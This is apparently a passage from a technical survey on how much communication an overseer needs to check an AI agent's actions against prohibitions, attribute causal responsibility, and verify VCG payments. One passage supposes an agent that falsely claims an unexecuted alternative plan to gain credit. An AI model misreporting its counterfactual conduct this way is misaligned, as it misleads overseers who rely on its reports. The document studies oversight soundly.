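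The next step is to show that the messages must convey at least a fixed amount about each item. Suppose the agent holds one bit u, the overseer holds one bit v, and they want to know whether both are 1. They can use any protocol for the n-item question by placing u and v at position i and filling in the other positions. For each other position, a coin toss made in advance determines which party enters 0, and the other party privately draws a random entry. No violation can occur outside position i, so the protocol's answer depends only on u and v. The messages therefore convey at least as much about item i as any one-item protocol must convey about u and v.

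The last step is to show that a one-item protocol cannot convey almost nothing. Suppose it did. Then (0,0) would produce nearly the same distribution of messages as (0,1), and also as (1,0), so (0,1) and (1,0) would produce nearly the same distribution as each other. Swapping the second inputs of these two cells gives (0,0) and (1,1). By the cut-and-paste lemma, the counterpart of rectangles for randomised protocols, such a swap leaves the distance between the two cells' message distributions exactly the same, under a suitable measure of distance. So (0,0) and (1,1) would also produce nearly the same messages, which is impossible because the protocol must usually tell the clean case (0,0) from the violation (1,1).

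A protocol with error at most ε must convey at least (1 − 2√ε)/4 bits per item. At 1% error that is a fifth of a bit, so a million items need at least 200,000 bits. The proof uses only inputs with no violation, so this much communication is needed even when the agent has done nothing wrong. If the parties knew in advance that there was no violation, they could answer without communicating, but they don't know this, and the protocol has to work on every input.

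Mark Braverman and colleagues found the exact constant in 2013, as *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017) recounts. For large n and a very small permitted error, the check requires about 0.4827 bits of communication per item, or roughly 483,000 bits for a million items. Using random bits therefore reduces communication by about half. Permitting more error lowers the information needed per item, but *Trading information complexity for error* (2016) shows that the reduction is small when the error is small.

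### Random inputs and Yao's principle

These bounds are for the worst-case inputs. An overseer that knows roughly how likely each pair of lists is might accept a protocol that is right for most pairs. Yao found a general connection between this problem and randomised protocols.

If a randomised protocol errs with probability at most ε on every input, it also errs with probability at most ε on inputs drawn from any given distribution. This probability is an average over the protocol's random bits, so at least one fixed choice of those bits gives an error no greater than the average. Fixing them gives a deterministic protocol that communicates no more bits and errs on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. So if every deterministic protocol with that error needs at least k bits, every such randomised protocol does too.

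Yao's principle turns a lower bound for random inputs into one for randomised protocols. *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity* (Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck, 2015) notes that this method can always give the best possible lower bound, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that for some input distribution the bound equals the amount of communication the best randomised protocol with shared random bits needs.

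Two simple choices for that distribution make the problem too easy. If each item is touched with probability one half and forbidden with probability one half, independently, the agent touches nothing forbidden with probability (3/4)^n. With 100 items that is about 3 in 10^13, so the overseer can announce a violation without hearing from the agent and almost always be right. Roughgarden next considers random lists of about √n items each, which make both outcomes reasonably likely. But the agent can then name every item it touched. With a million items, it names about 1,000 of them at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total.

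Babai, Frankl and Simon proved in 1986 that something similar holds whenever the two lists are independent, whatever their lengths. Some protocol with a small error then needs only on the order of √n log n bits. Bun gives a simpler protocol, which uses more bits but shows why independence helps. The parties look for an item that the agent may well have touched and the overseer may well have forbidden. They reveal their entries for that item and repeat the search. Since the lists are independent, each reveal has a real chance of exposing a violation, so the search is unlikely to last long. Once no such items remain, at least one party's entry for each item is nearly predictable, and the parties can send the predictable entries in compressed form. The total is roughly n^(2/3) bits, or about 10,000 for a million items.

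Bottesch and colleagues removed the logarithm from the 1986 bound, showing that on the order of √n bits are enough when the lists are independent. No protocol can improve on that rate. In *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*, Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that again uses rectangles. They draw about √n of the agent's possible lists at random and combine them into one set U. Touched lists inside U and forbidden lists outside it form a rectangle of clean cells. They show that if clean outcomes are reasonably likely, some choice of U gives a rectangle large enough to be useful.

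No item is on both the rectangle's touched lists and its forbidden lists, so the items on one of these two sides make up at most half of all the items. If the party on that side has one of the rectangle's lists, both parties can ignore every item outside that half. If not, they rule out the rectangle's lists on that side and try another rectangle. Halving the number of items takes on the order of √n bits the first time, √(n/2) the next, and so on, so the total is still on the order of √n.

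These methods fail when the lists are correlated. In the distribution Razborov used, each list contains a quarter of the items. The lists have nothing in common with probability 3/4 and share exactly one item with probability 1/4. With a million items, each list has 250,000 entries, and independent lists of that length would share about 62,500. Under Razborov's distribution, an item the agent touched is almost certainly not forbidden, so asking about uncertain items hardly ever exposes a violation. Razborov proved that any rectangle made up almost entirely of clean cells contains an exponentially small share of the probability. A protocol with a small error needs exponentially many such rectangles, and therefore a number of bits proportional to n.

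Bottesch and colleagues also measured how much correlation makes the problem hard. They used mutual information, the average number of bits that one list reveals about the other. If the mutual information is at most k bits, the communication needed is at most on the order of √(n(k + 1)) bits, and some distributions require that much. Ignoring constant factors, a million items can require 1,000 bits of communication when the lists are independent and 100,000 bits when they share 10,000 bits of information. The communication needed reaches the order of n only if the mutual information does too.

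### Short lists

The parties also need to communicate less when both lists are short. Håstad and Wigderson (2007), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness*, proved that if each list has k items and the parties share random bits, they need to exchange only on the order of k bits, however large n is. Without randomness, the number of bits they exchange is proportional to the number needed to specify k items out of n, so it still depends on n.

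In the protocol, the agent and the overseer share a sequence of random sets, each of which includes any given item with probability one half. The agent finds the first set that contains everything it touched and sends that set's position in the sequence. If the agent touched k items, a random set contains all of them with probability 1 in 2^k, so the position takes about k bits to write. The overseer then crosses out every forbidden item outside the set, since the agent cannot have touched it. If the agent touched nothing forbidden, this removes about half of the overseer's list. The overseer reports how many items are left, and whoever has the shorter list sends the next position.

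If each step halves a list, the positions take about k bits, then k/2 twice, then k/4 twice, and so on, for a total of about 3k bits plus the short reports. If too few items disappear from a list, the parties conclude that the agent touched something forbidden. Any item on both lists survives every step, so the protocol never clears an agent that committed a violation, but it can raise a false alarm. Naming the forbidden item, so that both parties can be certain of the violation, takes on the order of log n more bits.

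This requires much less communication than the general case, but it is impractical. An agent with 1,000 items would have to search through about 2^1000 random sets, a burden the model leaves out because it measures only communication. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) describes a simpler method in which the agent sends a short hash of each item, a random-looking string computed from the item's name. With 1,000 items on each list there are a million pairs to compare, and 27-bit hashes keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%. For a universe of a million items this saves nothing, because the full names take only 20 bits. It helps when the items are web addresses or file paths, whose names are much longer. The same paper gives a protocol that uses on the order of k bits in log* k rounds, where log* k is the number of times one must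 take logarithms to bring k down to 1 or less, which is 4 for k = 1,000.

Even if the agent's list is short, the check can require substantial communication. If the agent touched k of n items and the overseer's list may be of any length, either the agent sends on the order of k log(n/k) bits or the overseer sends far more. Pătraşcu proved this theorem, and *How to Compress Asymmetric Communication* (Ramamoorthy and Rao, 2015) gives a new proof. The agent can match its bound, up to a constant factor, by sending its compressed list. For 1,000 items out of a million, that list takes about 11,400 bits.

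### Which case fits an action log

An action log is usually short enough to send in full. Suppose an agent has access to a million files and opens 1,000 of them in a day. It can report all of them in 11,400 bits, with no risk of error and no assumption about what the overseer has forbidden. If the overseer has forbidden only 1,000 files, the protocol of Håstad and Wigderson would reduce this to roughly 3,000 bits. Saving about a kilobyte hardly justifies the extra complication, let alone the impossible search the protocol requires.

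Prohibitions also tend to have a simple structure, whereas the bound of n + 1 bits assumes that any of the 2^n possible lists may be the forbidden one. An overseer who always applies one of 1,000 standing policies can name the policy in 10 bits, and the agent can answer in one. A rule such as "open nothing outside this folder" therefore takes few bits to check, even though it forbids nearly every file. If the agent already knows the rule and is honest, its one-bit answer is enough.

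An agent that knows the rules avoids the forbidden items, so its log depends on the overseer's list, as in Razborov's distribution. The log and the list are more likely to be independent if the agent could not have known what was forbidden, for instance because the overseer hid decoy files among the real ones. Even then, the protocols for the independent case require both parties to know how likely each possible log and list is, and an overseer who has just deployed a new agent may have little idea what it will touch.

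The linear bound is most relevant to agents that do bulk work under long, irregular prohibitions that they cannot see in full. Suppose an agent updates 250,000 of a million patient records, and the overseer has a current list of 250,000 patients who have withdrawn consent. The agent worked from a slightly older list, so it avoided nearly all of them. The set of updated records and the overseer's list are both long, strongly correlated, and share at most a few patients, much like the inputs in Razborov's proof. If the overseer has to catch even one mistake, probably no protocol requires much less communication than sending one of the lists. Computers can exchange a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, almost instantly, so the amount of communication becomes a practical obstacle only when there are vastly more records or when a person has to read the messages.

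## Asking what would have happened without the agent

An overseer who has learned that the reservoir overflowed, or that an agent touched a forbidden file, may still not know what the agent contributed to that outcome. If the agent opened the valve, that may have caused the overflow, or the water may already have been so high that a smaller opening would have caused one too.

Asking what difference the agent made requires choosing a baseline x₀, which is what we imagine the agent did instead. The agent's but-for contribution is the pair of f(x,y), the outcome that occurred, and f(x₀,y), the outcome under the baseline with the overseer's state y unchanged. If the two are the same, the agent made no difference relative to that baseline. Courts make the same comparison in the but-for test.

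Suppose the agent set the valve to 3 when the level was 3, and the reservoir overflowed. Whether the agent caused the overflow depends on the baseline, which is where the valve would have been set without the agent. If the baseline is 0, the agent caused the overflow, but if it is 1, the agent did not, because 1 + 3 is also an overflow. How much the overseer and the agent must communicate to settle this depends on who knows the baseline.

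### A baseline that both parties know

If x₀ is public, such as "leave the valve at 1" or "do nothing", the overseer can work out the baseline outcome f(x₀,y) from x₀, y and the table, without hearing from the agent. The parties can run the best protocol for f, and then the overseer can announce the baseline outcome. Establishing the contribution therefore takes at most the bits needed to compute f plus the bits needed to name one outcome, which is a single bit for a yes/no question. This bound is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. If only the overseer has to learn the contribution, the extra bits are unnecessary.

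The bound can be slightly too high. For the valve with a baseline of 1, it gives four bits, but three are enough. The overseer first reports whether the level is at least 2. If it is, the overseer sends the exact level and the agent replies with the outcome. If it is not, the baseline outcome is dry, and the reservoir overflowed only if the valve was at 3 and the level was 1, which the parties can check with one bit each.

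An overseer who doesn't want to pick one baseline can ask whether any other choice by the agent would have changed the outcome. Each cell of column y shows the outcome of one possible choice, so an overseer who knows the actual outcome only has to check whether the column contains a different one. It does at every level except 0, where the reservoir stays dry at every setting.

This test is harsh on an agent that acted without knowing y. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test, based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In an outcome table, such an action is a row in which the outcome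 never occurs, which is what Garrabrant means by "can prevent". The valve agent is responsible for every overflow by this test, because it could have left the valve at 0. The test depends only on the table, so once the parties know the outcome, they don't need to communicate further.

The two tests can give different results. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) has an example in which two officers must both turn their keys to launch a nuclear strike. If only the first officer turns the key, the strike would have launched if the second had too. But the second officer could not have guaranteed a launch, because the first might have refused. By the stricter test, nobody is responsible for the launch not happening.

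### A baseline that only the agent knows

The overseer and the agent may need to communicate far more when the baseline depends on something only the agent knows. Suppose an agent has to update a company's network and has a tool that always finishes the job. Without the tool, it would have tried its own plan of restarting a set z of servers, which fails if any of them is locked. The agent knows z, and the overseer knows the set y of locked servers. Both know that the agent used the tool, so they don't need to exchange any bits to know that the update is done.

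Whether using the tool made a difference depends on whether the plan would have succeeded, which it would have only if z and y have no server in common. Checking this is set disjointness, the same problem as checking that an agent touched nothing forbidden. With a million servers, the parties need no bits to establish the outcome but 1,000,001 bits to establish the agent's contribution exactly. As with forbidden files, one shared server is enough to prove that the plan would have failed, but there is no comparably short proof that it would have succeeded.

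The gap depends on a promise that the agent used the tool. The protocol has to work only in that case, although z and y may be any sets. Without the promise, the agent might actually have carried out its plan, and finding the outcome would require 1,000,001 bits. More generally, if every possible baseline is also something the agent might actually have done, the parties can run the protocol for f twice, once with x and once with x₀. Finding the contribution then takes at most twice as many bits as finding the outcome. With a private baseline, it can take far more than that only if the agent's actual conduct is restricted to a part of the table where the outcome takes few bits to find, and the baseline is not.

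The same thing happens in a more ordinary case, where both parties already know that the agent opened a certain forbidden file. They need no further bits to establish that there was a violation. The overseer then asks whether there would still have been a violation if the agent had not opened that file. The baseline is now the agent's real log with one entry removed, so it is private, and the answer depends on whether the rest of the log contains another forbidden file. With a million files, an exact answer takes a million bits. If the overseer asks instead about the agent's whole conduct, the baseline is an empty log, which is public and never contains a violation.

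Research on AI agent failures often focuses on single steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have led to success, allowing later steps to change in response. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Both methods require knowing how the agents would have behaved. An overseer with working copies of the agents can run them to find out, but other overseers have to ask them.

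An agent that wants credit has a reason to answer dishonestly. Since it never carried out the alternative plan, there may be no record of it, and the agent can claim that it would have restarted every server. Fixing the baseline before the agent acts avoids both this problem and the extra communication.

### When no single action made a difference

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so no vote passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* pairs this example with one in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test too, although most people would say she broke the bottle.

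Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 that deals with such cases. They describe a situation by a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that determines its value from the others. A fact is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

1. The fact and the event both occurred.
2. Under some permitted contingency, which fixes the values of certain other variables, the event would not have occurred if the fact had been different.
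3. No smaller part of the fact meets the second condition.

The versions of the definition differ in which contingencies they permit. The original lets a contingency set variables to values they did not actually have, as long as the event still occurs when the supposed cause is left in place. The event must also still occur if any of the variables outside the contingency are restored to their actual values. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) recounts why Halpern and Pearl tightened this rule in 2005. In one example, A loads B's gun, B never fires, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death because it permits a contingency in which B fires and C doesn't.

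Halpern's later modified version lets us fix variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whatever else we fix, so his throw is not a cause. In the 11–0 election, no single vote is a cause under this version, but any six votes together are, because the candidate would have lost if those six people had switched.

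Chockler and Halpern also measure how close a cause came to being decisive. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1, and the other five have degree 0.

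This measure also assigns responsibility in cases where nobody is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's stricter test. In many US states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible under the stricter test. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because either one's refusal would have been decisive if the other had agreed.

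The degree of responsibility depends on which variables the model includes. Suzy's is 1/2 if they record only who threw, and 1 if they also record whose rock hit. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often hold one wrongdoer fully liable even when another also caused the harm. They treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. To assess an agent's blame, an overseer therefore needs to know what the agent believed, which may be private.

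Finding degrees of responsibility for a vote takes little communication, even when each of two parties holds only some of the ballots. Suppose n people vote, with n odd, and the winner receives s votes. A majority is t = (n + 1)/2, so s − t of the winner's other voters must switch before any one voter's switch would change the result. Each person who voted for the winner has degree of responsibility 1/(s − t + 1), which, for a given n, depends only on the winner's total.

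If the agent holds 500,000 ballots and the overseer holds 500,001, finding out who won means determining whether their two counts add up to at least 500,001. This is the overflow question again, and it takes 20 bits. To find the degree of responsibility as well, each party sends its count in 19 bits, for a total of 38, whereas sending one party's ballots would take half a million. No protocol can use fewer than 38 bits, because any change in one party's count changes either the winner or the degree. Each monochromatic rectangle is therefore a single cell, and 37 bits are too few for the roughly 250 billion cells.

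### Agents that respond to one another

Agents that act over several steps often react to what has already happened, which makes it harder to choose what to hold fixed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in a standard model where several agents act in turn or together, each seeing only part of the situation. In one of its examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

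If the assassin had not poisoned the water the first time, the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have poisoned it at the second chance. The smallest but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second, but it is odd to count leaving the water alone as part of what killed the victim. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this by holding the second action fixed as not poisoning, which makes the first poisoning the cause.

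But holding other choices fixed gives the wrong answer in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin, who is watching, poisons the other drink. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, the victim would have survived had the bodyguard chosen differently, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have switched drinks too, so neither choice would have prevented the death.

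Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined history as it had in the real one. They tested existing definitions on a team card game. In a version where the agents took 12 actions in total, most of the games they analysed had at least two actions that broke this rule under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and at least three under the but-for definition. Correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. To apply the new definition, an overseer needs to know what information each agent had at each step and how it would have responded to different information. Assessing the network update took a lot of communication because it required the same kind of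 private information.

Another approach is to assume that everyone else would have done their best to avoid the bad outcome. Mu and Najib (2026) use this baseline in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* to measure what each group of agents contributed. For example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Averaging over groups with the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a total among participants, gives the first car 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked. This baseline is public because it follows from the rules of the game, but it can be unrealistic. In the antidote example, it would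 assume that the assassin tries to keep the victim alive.

### Computing time and missing facts

Communication complexity doesn't measure the work each party does alone, and finding actual causes can take a lot of it. When every variable has two values, deciding whether one fact caused another under the original definition is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. When variables can have more values, it is complete for Σ₂, a class thought to be harder than NP. Someone has to find a suitable contingency and then check it against every way of restoring the other variables. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed that the 2005 version is harder still, even for two-valued variables.

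Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that the modified version is easier. Checking one candidate means answering one NP question, whether holding some set of variables fixed exposes the dependence, and also determining whether every smaller candidate fails. They also give the first algorithm guaranteed to list every actual cause and nothing else. It is practical for models of up to 15 variables, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

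Simple models are easier to analyse. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) shows that deciding causation takes polynomial time when the equations contain no negations, as in many plans where each task depends on earlier ones. Computing degrees of responsibility in such models is still NP-complete, but it takes polynomial time if the equations use only "and". *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) covers the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine into a system failure. Deciding causation in these takes polynomial time under the modified definition and is NP-complete under the two older ones.

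These results concern how hard it is to compute causes once the overseer has the facts. In the hard cases that Aleksandrowicz and colleagues construct, every variable copies a single external bit. An agent could tell the overseer everything that happened by sending that bit, and the overseer might still be unable to compute what caused what. In the network update, the difficulty is communication, since the update is easy to assess once both sets are in one place.

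| Question | Bits exchanged | Work once one party has all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the valve agent make a difference, against a public baseline of 1? | 3 | two additions |
| Did the tool make a difference, with a million servers and a private plan? | 1,000,001 | one pass through both sets |
| How responsible is each winning voter, out of 1,000,001 voters? | 38 | a few additions and a division |
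| Is this fact an actual cause, in the hard cases of Aleksandrowicz and colleagues? | at most 1 | no known polynomial-time method |

Approximate searches can reduce computing time considerably. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) calculates players' responsibility for losing card games. For a version of Euchre with ten cards per player, an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion simulated steps, while a search focused on promising changes needed at most 420,000 to find the same answer. But when the program had to infer the game's random events from the record of play, it often failed to recover the correct degrees of responsibility, even with enough steps to analyse most of its guesses exactly. More computing could not solve this problem because the record did not contain the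 missing information.

An overseer can lack such information without realising it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment for AI agents, restored them, and continued each with a fixed script. The environment's tools failed at random. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% failed. The restored copies always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring it made every run match the original.

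An overseer can therefore compute f(x₀,y) alone only if y includes everything besides the agent's action that affects the outcome, including chance events. Otherwise, new random failures may cause any difference between the real outcome and the baseline outcome. The final grade never changed in this experiment, so an overseer interested only in the grade would still have reached the right answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the original history to measure how closely a restored state reproduces what happened, before changing anything the agent saw or did.

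## Verifying one participant's marginal contribution to a shared allocation

The but-for comparisons above change what one agent did and hold everything else fixed. When several participants share a scarce resource, these comparisons can overstate one participant's contribution, because the others could have used whatever that participant took.

A team's marginal contribution to a shared allocation is the best total value the group can reach with it, minus the best total the group can reach without it. Suppose four teams want three time slots on a shared computer. Team 1 has enough jobs to fill all three slots, and each slot is worth 1 to it. Teams 2, 3 and 4 can use only one slot each, worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. The best allocation gives all three slots to team 1, for a total value of 3. Without team 1, the other teams would take one slot each, for a total of 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 =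 2. Team 1's marginal contribution is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, less than the full 3 because the slots would not have stood idle without it.

The counterfactual now depends on three private numbers, each held by a different team. Even if an overseer knows that team 1 got the slots and what the slots were worth to team 1, the overseer can't tell whether team 1 contributed nearly 3 or almost nothing.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

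Marginal contributions matter in auction theory because bidders have a reason to bid honestly when a payment rule leaves each of them with exactly its marginal contribution. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, uses this rule. Each participant reports a valuation, which lists what every bundle of goods is worth to it. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total value, then charges each participant the highest total value the others could have had without it, minus the total they get with it.

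Team 1 therefore pays 2 − 0 = 2. The other teams pay nothing, because removing any one of them wouldn't change what the rest get. Team 1's payoff is the value it receives minus its payment, or 3 − 2 = 1.

*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) shows why a participant's payoff always equals its marginal contribution. Let V(N) be the highest total value with everyone present, and V(N−i) the highest total without participant i. If i receives value v, the others receive V(N) − v. Participant i pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total, which is V(N−i) − (V(N) − v). Its payoff is v minus this payment, or V(N) − V(N−i).

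Under the same formula, participant i cannot do better than to report honestly. Its report cannot change V(N−i), so it can gain only if the mechanism chooses an allocation with a higher total of i's true value and the others' reported values. An honest report already leads the mechanism to the allocation that maximizes this total. If team 1 claimed that a slot was worth only 0.5, it would get one slot and pay 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, for a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1. If team 2 claimed that its job was worth 1.2, it would win a slot and pay 1 for something worth 0.9.

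Once all the reports are in one place, finding the payments requires only computation. *Inference Auctions* (2026) applies VCG payments to scheduling users' requests to an AI model. It gives an algorithm that finds all the payments together, which is faster than the obvious method of deleting each user's bids in turn and rerunning the scheduler. This computation is separate from the question of how many bits the participants must send to deliver their reports.

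### Finding the best allocation reveals prices

Establishing even the first term of a marginal contribution, the best total with everyone present, can require a lot of communication. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any protocol that finds a best allocation must also reveal prices that support it.

Supporting prices assign a price to every bundle, possibly a different one for each participant, and meet two conditions. No participant would get more value, net of price, from a different bundle, and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. These conditions guarantee that the allocation has the highest total value, because any other allocation would give the participants no more value net of prices and the seller no more revenue.

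The converse uses the certificates from the reservoir example. Suppose a certificate proves to all the participants that some allocation is best. Each participant would accept it under a range of valuations. For each participant, set the price of every other bundle, relative to the one it gets, at the largest extra value that any valuation in its range puts on that bundle. The participant then never prefers a different bundle at these prices. Now take any other allocation. Each participant checks only its own valuation, so the certificate would still pass if every participant had the valuation in its range that most favors its bundle in that other allocation. The chosen allocation must be best even then, so the prices in the other allocation can't add up to more than the prices in the chosen one.

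A fooling set shows how many prices verification can require. Suppose two participants divide items a and b. The first has valuation V, under which a is worth 3, b is worth 2 and the pair is worth 4. The other has a matching valuation V*, under which a bundle is worth 4 minus the value under V of the remaining items. Under V*, a is therefore worth 2, b is worth 1 and the pair is worth 4, so every division has a total value of 4. The same holds for valuation W, under which a, b and the pair are worth 3, 3 and 4, and its match W*, under which they are worth 1, 1 and 4.

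| Valuations of participants 1 and 2 | 1 gets both | 1 gets a, 2 gets b | 1 gets b, 2 gets a | 2 gets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V and V* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| W and W* | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| V and W* | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| W and V* | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A certificate that passed in both of the first two rows would also pass in the last two, but no division is best in both of those. Each valuation that participant 1 might have therefore needs its own certificate, so finding the best allocation takes at least as much communication as describing one participant's valuation in full. For L items, that description contains 2^L − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty bundle, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 items.

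Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. Selling everything as one bundle to the higher of two bidders always achieves at least half of the best total value. Nisan and Segal show that, with 40 items, guaranteeing any larger share of that value requires at least 16 gigabytes of messages, which they estimate would take 164 years to type. Much less communication is enough if the valuations have a suitable structure. For example, if raising the price of some items never reduces demand for the others, one price per item supports the best allocation.

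Segal extended the result to other choice rules in 2007, in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*. For a large class of rules, including stable matchings of workers to firms, a protocol must find a budget set for each participant, meaning a set of options in which the chosen outcome is that participant's favourite. These sets serve the same purpose as prices do for allocations.

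### One number to name, three to verify

The structure of the time slots makes the best allocation easy to check. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, compared how much communication it takes to check an allocation with how much it takes to check the VCG payments that go with it. In their model, an announcer sends the participants a certificate, and an outside observer is convinced if they all accept it.

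Lahaie and Parkes measure a certificate's length in real numbers instead of bits, and they don't count discrete information such as who gets which slot. With this measure alone, one could send three numbers as one by interleaving their digits. They rule this out, as Nisan and Segal do, by measuring messages so that a small change in a message can't drastically change its meaning.

One number is enough to verify who should get the slots. The announcer names a price of 0.95 per slot, team 1 confirms that it wants three at that price, and the others confirm that they want none. A single price works for any number of identical units and participants, as long as no unit is worth more to a participant than the one before it. But at this price, team 1's contribution could still be anything from 0.15 to 3, because the other teams' jobs could be worth anything from 0 to 2.85 in total.

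Verifying the payments requires that the same prices also support the best allocation after any one participant is removed. At the announced prices, team 2 must be content with no slot when team 1 is present and with one slot when team 1 is absent, which is possible only if the price of its slot is exactly 0.9. For the same reason, teams 3 and 4 must face prices of exactly 0.4 and 0.7. Team 1 can face the same price per slot as team 2, so three numbers are enough. The observer can then calculate team 1's payment. Sales to the other teams bring in 2 without team 1 and nothing with it, so team 1 pays 2.

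The announcer cannot state only the others' total of 2 and leave out the separate prices. Suppose the same certificate passed when the three jobs were worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and also when they were worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. Each team checks only its own number, so the certificate would also pass with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Those add up to 2.1, which makes team 1's contribution 0.9 instead of 1. Any two different lists of values differ for at least one team, and swapping that team's value alone changes the total. So each list needs its own certificate, even though many lists give the same contribution.

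The argument also works when communication is measured in bits. Suppose everyone knows that a slot is worth 1 to team 1, and that the other teams' values are multiples of 0.001 below 1. The allocation then needs no communication. Team 1's contribution has 2,998 possible values, so 12 bits are enough to specify it, but verifying it takes 30 bits because there are a billion possible lists of the other teams' values.

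Lahaie and Parkes prove that verifying VCG payments and verifying prices of this stronger kind always take the same amount of communication. For n participants, they find:

| Setting | Numbers to verify the best allocation | Numbers to verify VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
| One item | 1 | 1 |
| l identical units, each worth no more than the last | 1 | at least the smaller of l and n − 1, and exactly l if n is greater than l |
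| m different items, each participant wanting only one | the smaller of m and n − 1 | the same |
| n goods with n units of each, under their substitutes condition | order n | order n² |

A single item requires no extra communication because the winner's contribution depends on only one other number, the runner-up's value, which is also the price. When the items differ and each participant wants only one, the lowest supporting prices equal the VCG payments and remain valid when any participant leaves. Extra communication is needed when one participant's departure frees several units that different participants would take, as with team 1's slots.

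An overseer could instead verify the best allocation for the full group and then for each group with one participant missing. For l identical units and more than l participants, this takes up to 2l + 1 numbers, or seven for the three slots, so it never takes much more than twice the minimum. When there are at least as many units as participants, the exact minimum is an open question. Lahaie and Parkes's lower bounds also apply to finding the payments.

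### Payments that take far more bits than the outcome

So far the payments have served to measure contribution. A mechanism designer usually wants them to influence behaviour, and any payments that make honesty each participant's best strategy are enough. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, asked how many extra bits of communication such payments require. The usual standard is ex post incentive compatibility, which means that no participant could gain by departing from the protocol when the others follow it, even knowing everyone else's private information.

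In the simplest example, two bidders want one item. The first bidder could report its value, and the second could reply with one bit indicating whether its own value is higher. This determines who should win, but if the first bidder wins, it has to pay roughly what the item is worth to the second, which the second has not reported.

Fadel and Segal proved that the extra communication is at most exponential. A protocol that exchanges at most b bits is a tree with at most 2^b − 1 inner nodes. The participants can report in advance what they would send at every node that belongs to them, which takes at most 2^b − 1 bits. These reports determine what the outcome would have been if any one participant had behaved differently, which is enough to compute suitable payments if any exist. However, the largest gap Fadel and Segal could demonstrate under this standard was one bit.

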